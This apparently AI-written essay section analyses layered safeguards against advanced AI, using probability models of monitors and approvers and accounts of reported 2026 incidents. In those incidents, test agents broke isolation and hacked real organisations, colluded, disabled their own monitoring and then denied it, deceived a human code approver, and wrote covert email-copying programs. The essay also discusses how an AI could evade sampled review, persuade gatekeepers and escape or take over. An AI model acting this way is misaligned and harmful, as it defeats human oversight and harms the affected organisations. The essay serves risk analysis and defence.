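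After the second layer, more layers of the same kind hardly help. Adding a battery to just one of the three layers would help much more, cutting the joint failure rate from 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent, because that layer would keep working during a power cut.

Layers can be even more reliable together than they would be if they failed independently. If a guard sleeps only at night and a dog sleeps only by day, a burglar never finds both asleep. Designers can aim for this by choosing each layer to cover the known gaps in the others.

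### Repeated attempts

A failure rate of 0.1 per cent sounds low, but an AI may be able to try many times. The chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63 per cent.

This assumes that the AI can fail without consequences. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 1 per cent chance that people notice it and shut the AI down for good. The AI then has about a 9 per cent chance of ever succeeding, however many attempts it is willing to make. If people catch one failed attempt in ten this way, that falls to about 1 per cent. Better detection can therefore reduce the risk more than another barrier would, as the RAND researchers hoped, but only if people act on what they detect. If they restart the AI each time with the same weaknesses in place, it can start trying again.

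The attempts may not be independent either. An AI that learns from each failure will have better odds on later attempts.

### Reviewing a sample of actions

Carlsmith's overseer, who checks one action in a thousand, is one case of a general formula. If reviewers check a randomly chosen fraction *f* of an AI's actions, each harmful action has a chance of 1 − *f* of going unchecked. If the AI's plan takes *m* harmful actions, the chance that reviewers check at least one of them is

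1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*.

| Harmful actions in the plan | Reviewers check 1% | Reviewers check 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 41% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 99.5% |

Sampling works well when an AI takes many harmful actions and badly when it takes only a few. To have a 95 per cent chance of checking at least one of five harmful actions, reviewers would have to check about 45 per cent of everything the AI did.

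The formula also holds only if reviewers recognise every harmful action they check. If they recognise only half, checking 10 per cent of actions is no better than checking 5 per cent perfectly, and the chance of catching the five-action plan falls from 41 to about 23 per cent. An AI that could predict which actions the reviewers would check could avoid the checks altogether.

### An attacker who looks for the gap

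All these figures treat attacks as random. Suppose an AI could try any of 10,000 plans, and each of three independent layers misses 1,000 of them. About ten plans would get past all three. A plan chosen at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of being one of the ten, but an AI that can work out which ten they are will succeed almost every time. The layers' independence protects people only while the attacker cannot tell which plans they all miss, and a superintelligence would be better than anyone at working that out.

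An AI may also weaken the layers themselves. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reported that agents running on OpenAI's models had weakened internal safety monitoring, and that one of them later denied it. If an AI can interfere with its monitor, that monitor is not independent of the other safeguards, because an agent that gets past one of them may be able to disable the monitor too.

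Rising ability can also be a common cause of failure. If a more capable model raises each layer's failure rate from 10 to 50 per cent, the joint failure rate of three independent layers rises 125-fold, from 0.1 to 12.5 per cent. If one of the three is a barrier that does not depend on the attacker's intelligence and stays at 10 per cent, the joint rate is only 2.5 per cent. This is a good reason to combine such barriers with layers that weaken as the attacker becomes more capable, instead of adding more layers of the weaker kind.

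### Which alignment techniques fail together?

It is hard to tell in advance whether real safeguards share weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, tried to find out for seven alignment techniques. These techniques aim to give an AI safe motives rather than shield people from it, but the problem of joint failure is the same.

Dung and Mai considered seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

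- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for it, or to accept a less capable AI.
- **Jumps:** AI ability becomes extreme or rises suddenly.
- **Deception:** models begin to fake good behaviour early in their development.
- **Collusion:** AI systems work together against their overseers.
- **Spread:** training in one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
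- **Checking:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Where it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | Jumps, deception, spread, checking, generalisation |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers by written rules | The same five, and collusion |
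| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, and collusion |
| Debate | A judge chooses between two AIs that argue | Jumps, collusion, spread, checking, generalisation; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers adjust internal activity linked to ideas such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | The system predicts events but has no goals | Cost; jumps and collusion are unclear |
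| Iterated amplification | People divide hard tasks among weaker AIs and train a stronger one on the results | Cost, generalisation |

The three techniques that fit most easily into companies' existing training methods share five weaknesses, so using all three adds less protection than it seems to. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness in the table, generalisation, so they complement each other better. But nobody has shown that debate works as part of training a leading model.

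These ratings are the judgments of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory and do not measure how often the techniques fail. The paper is also inconsistent in places. For example, its text lists two weaknesses of iterated amplification, deception and collusion, that are missing from its table. Techniques that share a weakness also need not fail together, since early deception might defeat human feedback in one model and AI feedback in another.

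Cost differs from the other six conditions because it affects whether developers use a safeguard at all. If they leave one out to save money, it provides no protection.

### A person at the door

Many plans for containing AI use human approval as the last layer, but the AI may be able to persuade somebody to give that approval.

From 2002, Yudkowsky tested this informally in the AI-box experiments, role-plays in which he played an AI trying to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. The gatekeeper had to exchange typed messages with him for at least two hours but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Yudkowsky could not offer real money, and a release counted only if the gatekeeper made it deliberately, not through a trick of wording. He reported winning both games in 2002, then one of three later games with thousands of dollars at stake.

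The players agreed to reveal only the results, so nobody else can examine the arguments. The gatekeepers knew that they were not guarding a real AI. One of them might have released Yudkowsky because a win for him would draw attention to the danger, a reason that would not apply to a real gatekeeper. We cannot tell whether this happened without the transcripts. Five games are also very little evidence of how often the method works, since three wins would be unsurprising whether his true success rate was 30 or 85 per cent.

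If the reported results are accurate, even people who have decided to say no sometimes give in. We cannot use these results to estimate how often trained staff would give in to a superintelligence.

### How persuasive are current models?

The evidence about AI persuasion is now much better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and published their plans for each in advance. In the first three, people rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a statement about British policy, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who argued for the statement, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

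The human debaters included four world champions. They voted on which policies to argue for, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. After the AI beat them, 43 returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen people | 8.2 |
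| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 4.1 |
| The same 43, against an AI limited to human speed and length | 0.0 |

No individual human was more persuasive than the AI was on average. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

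The last row of the table suggests why the AI won. It normally wrote replies of nearly 300 words in less than a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable factual claims in each conversation, but only 12 when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its replies. Persuasion increased with the number of claims, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People could barely tell when a partner had made things up.

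When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about elections but much less so about a gatekeeper, who has to stay persuaded only long enough to let an AI out.

The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers, not gatekeepers. They had no duty to refuse and no warning that the argument might be a trap, and most of the effects were modest shifts of opinion. But among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group. A person with clear instructions and more at stake would probably resist more often.

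The results also suggest an easy precaution. Approvers could accept only short messages from an AI and wait before answering. In the experiment, similar limits reduced the AI's persuasiveness to that of a coached debater, who still moved opinion by 9.7 points. Such limits might be less effective against a superintelligence, which could find a short message that worked.

### Do more approvers help?

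People can also divide the power to approve among several approvers, as they can divide a secret. If each approver wrongly agrees 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, three approvers will all wrongly agree only 0.1 per cent of the time.

But approvers who hear the same argument may not make independent mistakes. Suppose an AI has 100 arguments for a dangerous action. Ten of them persuade any given approver 90 per cent of the time, and the other 90 work 1 per cent of the time. An argument chosen at random then persuades one approver about 10 per cent of the time, as before. It persuades all three about 7 per cent of the time, over 70 times as often as if their mistakes were independent. An AI that knew which arguments were best would always use one of those, and would persuade all three approvers 73 per cent of the time. If there were ten approvers, it would still persuade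 all of them 35 per cent of the time.

Requiring several approvers therefore protects well against a bribe, a careless mistake or an argument tailored to one person's beliefs, but much less against an argument that works on nearly everyone.

Approvers will be more independent if they have different jobs. One could check the AI's factual claims against a source that the AI cannot alter. Another could see the requested action but not the argument for it, and so could not be persuaded by that argument, but would also refuse some sensible requests without knowing the reasons for them. An approver who becomes suspicious should be able to stop the request and warn the others, since otherwise the AI can try again with a different group.

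### What happened when current models got out

Three organisations that tested AI systems' hacking skills in 2026 found that the systems had acted against real targets.

The most serious case was at OpenAI. In July, models in an internal test got past controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to a security problem on 5 July did not understand its significance. They fixed what they had found and let the tests resume, and by 8 July the models were back on the internet. The main intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July, but OpenAI's security alarm did not go off until 19 July, three days after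 Hugging Face publicly reported a breach.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the missed warnings in May and the late detection therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own publications.

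OpenAI had many layers of defence but was not using most of them. It ran the test without the safeguards on its public products or the monitoring of models' written reasoning that it used elsewhere. The company had reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. That one decision removed several layers at once, a common-cause failure that required no attacker. The main remaining layer was isolation, which had passed OpenAI's checks, but the agents found flaws in it that nobody had known about.

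The agents' attempts were not independent either. Most of the agents were supposed to work alone, but they found a way to share discoveries, so one agent's partial success helped others get further. OpenAI found that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up on a task that looked impossible, and some tried increasingly risky ways to complete it.

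After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and nobody noticed them at the time. Two of the organisations had not detected the intrusion before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

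Here the barrier had never been in place. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a testing contractor, left the models with internet access, although they were told that they had none and that everything was a simulation. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A fault that rare is easy to miss in a small trial but likely to cause harm when a company runs this many tests.

Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular had overseen. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, and said the models had not subverted the safeguards. He has given few technical details, so outsiders cannot fully check this. If he is right, four companies with separate safety teams shared a weakness in the contractor they all used.

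*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 test runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the test and took action against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious, the agent tried to get malicious code into publicly used software and to deceive the person who had to approve it.

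This activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. General security monitoring then detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test in real time. Misconfiguration contributed less than in Anthropic's case. Some instructions misled the agent into treating the task as impossible within the permitted limits, but in other runs an agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed.

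### Later incidents

*Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a second-hand account on the Russian website andreyex.ru, describes more cases from an October experiment by the research company Trajectory Labs. The company gave agents an impossible task and told them never to stop, and they repeatedly tried to get into the real website of the research group Epoch AI. Some went back to the real site after the researchers had moved the experiment to a copy. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

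Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. California has since sued the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. That figure comes from the lawsuit rather than an independent count. OpenAI has agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its models and monitoring systems, which may produce better figures.

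The OpenAI, AISI and Trajectory Labs cases all involve hard or impossible tasks. Developers could address this shared cause directly by ensuring that tasks have a permitted solution and by training agents to stop when they cannot find one. OpenAI and AISI both plan such changes.

### Safeguards that held

Some layers did work. In AISI's most serious case, the person in charge of the software rejected the malicious code, even though the agent had invented people to support it. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. None of the agents tried to break out of the environment that separated them from AISI's own systems, so that barrier went untested. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

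The refusal is also evidence about using several approvers. The agent tried to make it look as if independent people had endorsed its request. A system that only counted approvals might have accepted these apparent endorsements, but the human reviewer still looked at the code.

In the Anthropic cases, the newest of the three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real, although it had already gone further than Anthropic wanted. The oldest recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. The difference may reflect better training, but Anthropic points out that three unplanned incidents are not a controlled comparison. It also states that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked these actions.

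After the breach, OpenAI tested some of the safeguards it had not been using. When it added the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack the systems around them fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. It also calculated that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These results are encouraging, but the tests favoured the safeguards because the investigators already knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

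OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This rule makes detection more useful, because an alarm stops further attempts only if somebody acts on it. But the monitoring may be getting weaker. According to OpenAI's safety report on a later model, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that model evaded such monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests.

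### From these models to a superintelligence

The safeguard failures in 2026 are more informative about a superintelligence than the successes. A superintelligence could presumably get past any barrier that a current model can, unless people repair the barrier first, and it might also get past barriers that current models failed to breach or didn't try to. The reviewer who rejected the malicious code could see through that agent's deception, but he might not see through a superintelligence's.

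In most of the failures, however, people had switched layers off, left a connection open or ignored a warning, so the complete defence was not tested. The incidents are strong evidence that skilled organisations do not always use their barriers properly, but they do not show that well-designed barriers would fail if everyone used them properly. The possibility of such mistakes limits every guarantee in the earlier sections. If there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody has set up a wall incorrectly, and an AI would find the mistake, then even a perfect proof about the wall as designed cannot reduce the risk below 1 per cent. An independent check of the real wall could, provided that the checkers do not make the same mistake.

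The record also contains only the incidents that somebody noticed. Anthropic's models broke into real systems in April, and the company had no reason to suspect a problem until its staff searched the records in July. An AI that was better at hiding its actions could go undetected for much longer.

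## Can society be protected from an AI that has escaped?

The agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 ran in tests that people could still stop. An AI that had fully escaped would be harder to deal with. Anthony Aguirre, head of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, says in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that an AI could find ways to run on outside computers, where its developers could no longer turn it off. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. Sceptics reply that the incidents so far reflect careless security, not unusually capable AI.

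After an escape, the remaining shields are the ones around whatever the AI might attack.

### When more investment helps attackers, and when it helps defenders

The offence–defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study how this balance changes when both sides invest more. A wall along half a border does little good, because an invader can go round it. Doubling the wall's length closes the gap and far more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line had this weakness in 1940, when Germany attacked where the line did not reach.

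Their model of cyberattacks works in a similar way. A system has *N* flaws that nobody has found yet. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The expected number of flaws that the attacker can use is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

The table applies this formula to a system with ten flaws. The last column gives the attacker twice the defender's ability.

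| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker finds as many | Usable flaws if the attacker finds twice as many, up to ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

At first the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws to use. Once the defender has found half of them, more searching by both leaves the attacker with fewer. An attacker with twice the ability has more flaws to use in the meantime but also ends up with none. In this model, defenders do not have to match the attacker's ability as long as they can find every flaw.

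The model's assumptions might not hold against a superintelligence. Some flaws might be too subtle for any defender to recognise. If two of the ten were like this, an AI that found all ten could always use those two, however much the defenders spent. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear, but programmers add them all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win in the long run only if they can find most flaws faster than new ones arrive.

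A low average loss does not mean safety when one flaw is enough for a catastrophe. If each side finds nine of ten flaws, the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding the one the defender missed. Andrew Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use "balance" for several things, including the cost of attacks and the damage they do. For a superintelligence, the worst successful attack matters more than average losses, which may be the right measure for ordinary crime.

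Other kinds of attack may not fit the pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it holds for missile defence, and it would not apply to a weapon that exploits something other than a finite list of gaps.

If attackers and defenders search for flaws with similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same ones. This would help defenders by leaving attackers with fewer flaws that the defenders have missed.

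### Intelligence, knowledge and control

An AI that finds a flaw still has to be able to reach it and do something harmful with it. Luuk therefore separates three things that arguments about superintelligence often run together:

- **Intelligence** is how well an agent chooses ideas that turn out to work, given what it already knows.
- **Knowledge** is what it can look up without doing experiments or breaking into anything.
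- **Control** is the set of actions it is permitted and able to carry out.

He scores each from 0 to 1 and combines them into a rough formula for an agent's competence:

*I* × *K* × *C* + *K* × *C* + *C*.

The first term stands for discovering new ways to act, the second for following known procedures, and the third for the power to act without much understanding. An autocrat of ordinary ability can do enormous harm through the third term alone, while a genius without knowledge is much more limited. Luuk's example is Archimedes, who could not have worked out relativity because he lacked the mathematics and measurements it rests on.

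If an AI scores 1 for intelligence and 0.5 each for knowledge and control, its competence is 1. Removing all its intelligence would lower this to 0.75, while halving its control would lower it to 0.5. Control has the larger effect because it multiplies every term in the formula, so the result is consistent with Luuk's advice to restrict control first but is not independent evidence for it. Luuk calls the formula an accounting device, not a measured law. It also leaves out how the three scores affect one another, and a superintelligence could use its intelligence to gain control.

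Luuk deals with that possibility separately, in a chain of six conditions for a fast catastrophe, meaning one that happens within minutes to a couple of weeks.

| Condition | What happens in a fast catastrophe | What could prevent or slow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence | A superintelligence exists | Not building one |
| 2. Existing knowledge | It already knows enough, or it meets condition 3 | Keeping dangerous knowledge secret |
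| 3. New knowledge | It quickly learns whatever is missing | Experiments that take months or years |
| 4. Control | It quickly gains control of something that can cause a catastrophe | Separate approvals, physical keys and isolated systems |
| 5. Competence | Its knowledge and control together make it able to cause the catastrophe | Nothing, since Luuk treats this step as automatic |
| 6. Misuse | It quickly uses that ability | Alignment |

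Together, these conditions are sufficient for a fast catastrophe, but a slower disaster or an accident could still happen if a defence prevented one of them.

An escaped AI's attack is most likely to fail at a step where the AI has to invent something physical. A new drug, for example, takes days or weeks to make, longer to test for toxicity, and years to try on patients. Luuk argues that a superintelligence would have better ideas about what to test but would still have to wait for the results. This delay gives no protection if existing knowledge is enough or if the whole attack is digital.

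### Luuk's simulations

To estimate how much intelligence speeds up discovery, Luuk simulated agents that search for useful ideas among many worthless ones. An agent tests one idea at a time, and some ideas become testable only after earlier discoveries. A test takes one unit of time in the digital setting and 100 in the physical one.

Intelligence affects only the choice of what to test next. The superintelligent agent picks the best available idea 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random. A "regular" agent picks the best idea 10 per cent of the time, and a near-random agent picks it less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

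Luuk then required authorisation for ten of the discoveries that most others depend on. Testing one of these took 20 times as long as usual in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one. The figures are the average time each agent needed to make every discovery open to it.

| Setting | Near-random agent | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Superintelligent lead over near-random | Superintelligent lead over regular |
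|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 814 | 90 | 10.5 | 77 times | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with authorisation | 927 | 146 | 51.5 | 18 times | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 80,626 | 8,753 | 979 | 82 times | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with authorisation | 79,062 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 43 times | 5.5 times |

The lead shrinks most, from 77 to 18 times and from 82 to 43 times, when the comparison is with an agent that chooses almost blindly. The regular agent is a better stand-in for human defenders, and the lead over it starts out much smaller.

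Luuk concludes that authorisation points are especially effective against a superintelligence, which is true in proportional terms. In the digital setting, they made the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long and the regular agent 1.6 times as long. But in absolute terms they delayed the superintelligent agent less, by 41 units of time compared with 56. Even with authorisation points, the superintelligent agent finished well before a regular agent that faced none.

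A smaller lead for the superintelligence does not guarantee that people trying to stop an escaped AI will have enough time to act. In another of Luuk's scenarios, the agents already have most of the knowledge they need and few ideas are worthless. The superintelligence is then only about twice as fast, but even the near-random agent finishes in 23 units. If those discoveries made a catastrophe possible, a much less intelligent agent would be dangerous too.

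### How much follows from the assumptions?

Luuk also derives a ceiling on the superintelligence's lead. If *r* is the share of available ideas that would work, an agent that picks the best idea with probability β chooses a working one with probability

β + (1 − β)*r*.

If one idea in 100 would work, the superintelligent agent picks a working idea about 8.3 times as often as the regular agent. If half would work, it does so only 1.7 times as often. Because the two values of β are 0.9 and 0.1, this ratio can never exceed nine, however difficult the problem is.

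This limit comes from the score that Luuk gives the regular agent, not from a limit on what intelligence can achieve. If an agent already picks the best idea one time in ten, no other agent can do more than ten times better. If human scientists picked the best idea only one time in a thousand on some problem, the same formula would allow a thousandfold lead.

The other important assumption in the simulations is that intelligence never changes the tests themselves. Agents typically made about ten discoveries, and the superintelligent agent needed little more than one test for each, so it could hardly have gone faster without testing several ideas at once. If one physical experiment could have settled all ten, the agent's time would have fallen from 979 units to about 100.

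People sometimes skip tests in this way. The physicists of the Manhattan Project never set off a complete uranium bomb before the attack on Hiroshima, because they were confident the design would work. But they had spent years measuring the materials and testing the parts. The example supports Luuk's view that knowledge of the physical world begins with experiments, but it also shows that the last step towards a catastrophe may not require an experiment.

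Luuk acknowledges that a fixed testing time is his model's strongest assumption. He argues that a faster testing method would itself need testing. That would delay only the method's first use, and he accepts that better instruments could greatly speed up later experiments. His simulations include neither this speed-up nor several copies of an AI running experiments in parallel.

The result about authorisation also assumes that the agent always waits, and cannot forge an approval, persuade the person who grants it or bypass the barrier. The simulations therefore measure how much time a working barrier adds, but not whether the barrier would work. They may even underestimate the time, because a digital authorisation in them lasts only as long as 20 tests. If an AI ran one test a second and a person took an hour to answer, the wait would last as long as 3,600 tests. A compulsory delay that software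 cannot shorten could be very useful in a digital system, provided that every route to the harm goes through it.

### Could defenders with AI keep up?

Nobody fights back in Luuk's simulations, but the dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is about what happens when people do. In one of its endings, a superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the AI extraordinary abilities but leaves everyone else's defences much as they are. He argued that defenders would also have far better technology in a world where AI advances that quickly.

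Against disease, he suggests combining cleaner indoor air with rapid detection of infections and other measures. For example, suppose each infected person would normally infect 15 others, and three independent measures each block 60 per cent of transmission. Together they let through 6.4 per cent, so each person infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out.

These measures work against a disease that spreads in the expected way. A superintelligence could look for one they don't cover, and defenders might not find a treatment in time even with better AI. In an example from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), a very capable protein-prediction AI may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the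 advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

Buterin is more convincing about cyber security, where he expects defenders to win eventually because AI can help them remove flaws from software. This matches the high-investment end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, where further investment by both sides favours defenders. AI-written proofs of the kind ARIA is funding could bring that stage closer. The danger is that, until then, better tools on both sides may help attackers more.

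Against persuasion, he proposes that people use their own AI assistants to warn them of manipulation. An assistant that checked facts could catch the false claims that people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments missed. But people would have to use the assistant and believe it over a more charming AI, and the assistant must not collude with the AI it warns against.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the opposite case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that people would lose to a superintelligence, even though nobody can say how, because it would exploit parts of the world that people do not understand. They compare humanity to Aztecs watching the first Spanish ships arrive, who might have guessed that the strangers were dangerous but had no reason to imagine guns. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere because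 people would not get a second chance.

The comparison is a good warning against relying on defences that have to recognise the attack, but the Spaniards did not win through better weapons alone. The Aztecs drove them out of the capital in 1520, and the city fell a year later to a force made up mostly of local allies, after smallpox had killed many of its defenders. This is not very comforting, because an AI could also recruit human allies and spread disease.

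The two sides also imagine different defenders. Buterin's defenders have AI systems that they can trust and that are only somewhat weaker than the attacker. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that shares human aims, so a defender's AI would be another threat. If they are right, people could not safely use the AI that defence requires, so it would not help them much even if defence had the advantage over attack. If trustworthy AI is possible, much depends on how far it lags behind the most dangerous AI.

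### Who would actually have the defences?

Good defensive technology helps only the organisations that install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies this limit to Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, which assumes that companies invest in defence. If attackers invest and a company does not, the company never reaches the point where more investment helps defenders.

Society has a poor record of securing its computers. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann write in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that engineers have known most of the techniques for building largely secure computer systems since the 1960s and 1970s. But companies have built a multi-trillion-dollar industry on insecure foundations, and few want to start again. They expect that even after a disastrous attack, people would spend more on familiar methods that do not work, because those count as best practice.

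They suggest building secure systems alongside the old ones until the new ones can take over, as personal computers once displaced mainframes. Cities take a similar approach to earthquakes when they require owners to strengthen old buildings during renovations. Gradual replacement is realistic over decades but would be much too slow if an AI escaped next year. AI could speed up the rebuilding, though hospitals and water companies would still have to install the new software and check that their equipment worked with it.

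Peterson and colleagues also revive Drexler's 1986 proposal for an "active shield" of many automatic systems that detect attacks, respond to them and watch one another. No single authority would control the shield. It would spread defences widely, but would need secure computers that most organisations do not yet have.

### Measures of last resort

If those defences failed, governments might consider desperate measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Vermeer assumes an AI that has spread, or is about to spread, around the world and threatens a catastrophe.

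The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the resulting electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, a windowless building with metal sides weakens the pulse about tenfold, and the data centres that matter most may be well shielded. The power grid would probably suffer more than the AI's computers. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

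Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but might be impossible. Engineers designed it to keep working when parts of it fail. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run the central servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Shutting those servers down would hinder people much more than an AI, which could use the numbers directly. Cutting the physical connections would mean dealing with more than 1,500 exchange points, by one count, and over 600 existing or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Success would only slow the AI's spread, and people would then have to remove it from every infected computer without the internet to help them coordinate.

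The remaining option is to send other AI systems after the escaped AI. One type would copy itself widely and use up the computing power it needs. Another would hunt for its copies and delete them. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but they are highly speculative. Strict controls on a hunter might make it lose to an AI that has none, but without them it might become a second escaped AI. A hunter's main advantage is that people could give it whole data centres, whereas the escaped AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

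Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, even in combination, and that this makes prevention more important. His study does not cover local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, or plans that countries agree in advance. He recommends such planning because it would allow responses that nobody could organise during a crisis. His findings are therefore strong evidence against waiting until an AI has spread across the world, but not against responding earlier.

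### Warning time

Defenders can respond early only if somebody notices the escape. Suppose an escaped AI starts on one computer and doubles the number it controls every day. After a week it has 128 computers, after two weeks about 16,000, and after 20 days about a million. An eight-day delay, like OpenAI's in the Hugging Face breach, would multiply the number of computers it controls by 256.

Real growth would depend on how many vulnerable computers the AI could find and whether its activity attracted attention. An AI that expected people to react might grow slowly or stay hidden until it was ready. RAND found that developers and governments have no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response to a loss of control. Even a timely alarm could therefore lead to days of argument about what to do. RAND also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources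 before anyone detects it.

Warning time helps defenders most when the AI still has physical work to do. The AI in Vermeer's scenario can already survive without human maintainers, but an AI that couldn't would need people to run power stations, replace broken machines and make chips, and killing them too soon would harm it. Building robots and factories to replace those people would take time and be hard to hide. During that period, defenders could cut off electricity or seize equipment, and widely available defensive AI could help them find where the escaped AI was running.

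An attack that needs only digital steps gives defenders much less time. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, but he expects AI to change the conditions that have held them back. An AI that could already shut down power grids and payment systems would not need a new invention or a robot factory to do enormous harm. The useful defences would be ones that people had installed beforehand, such as manual controls at the power station and a physical key that cannot be turned remotely.

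## What is a defence worth if it cannot be guaranteed?

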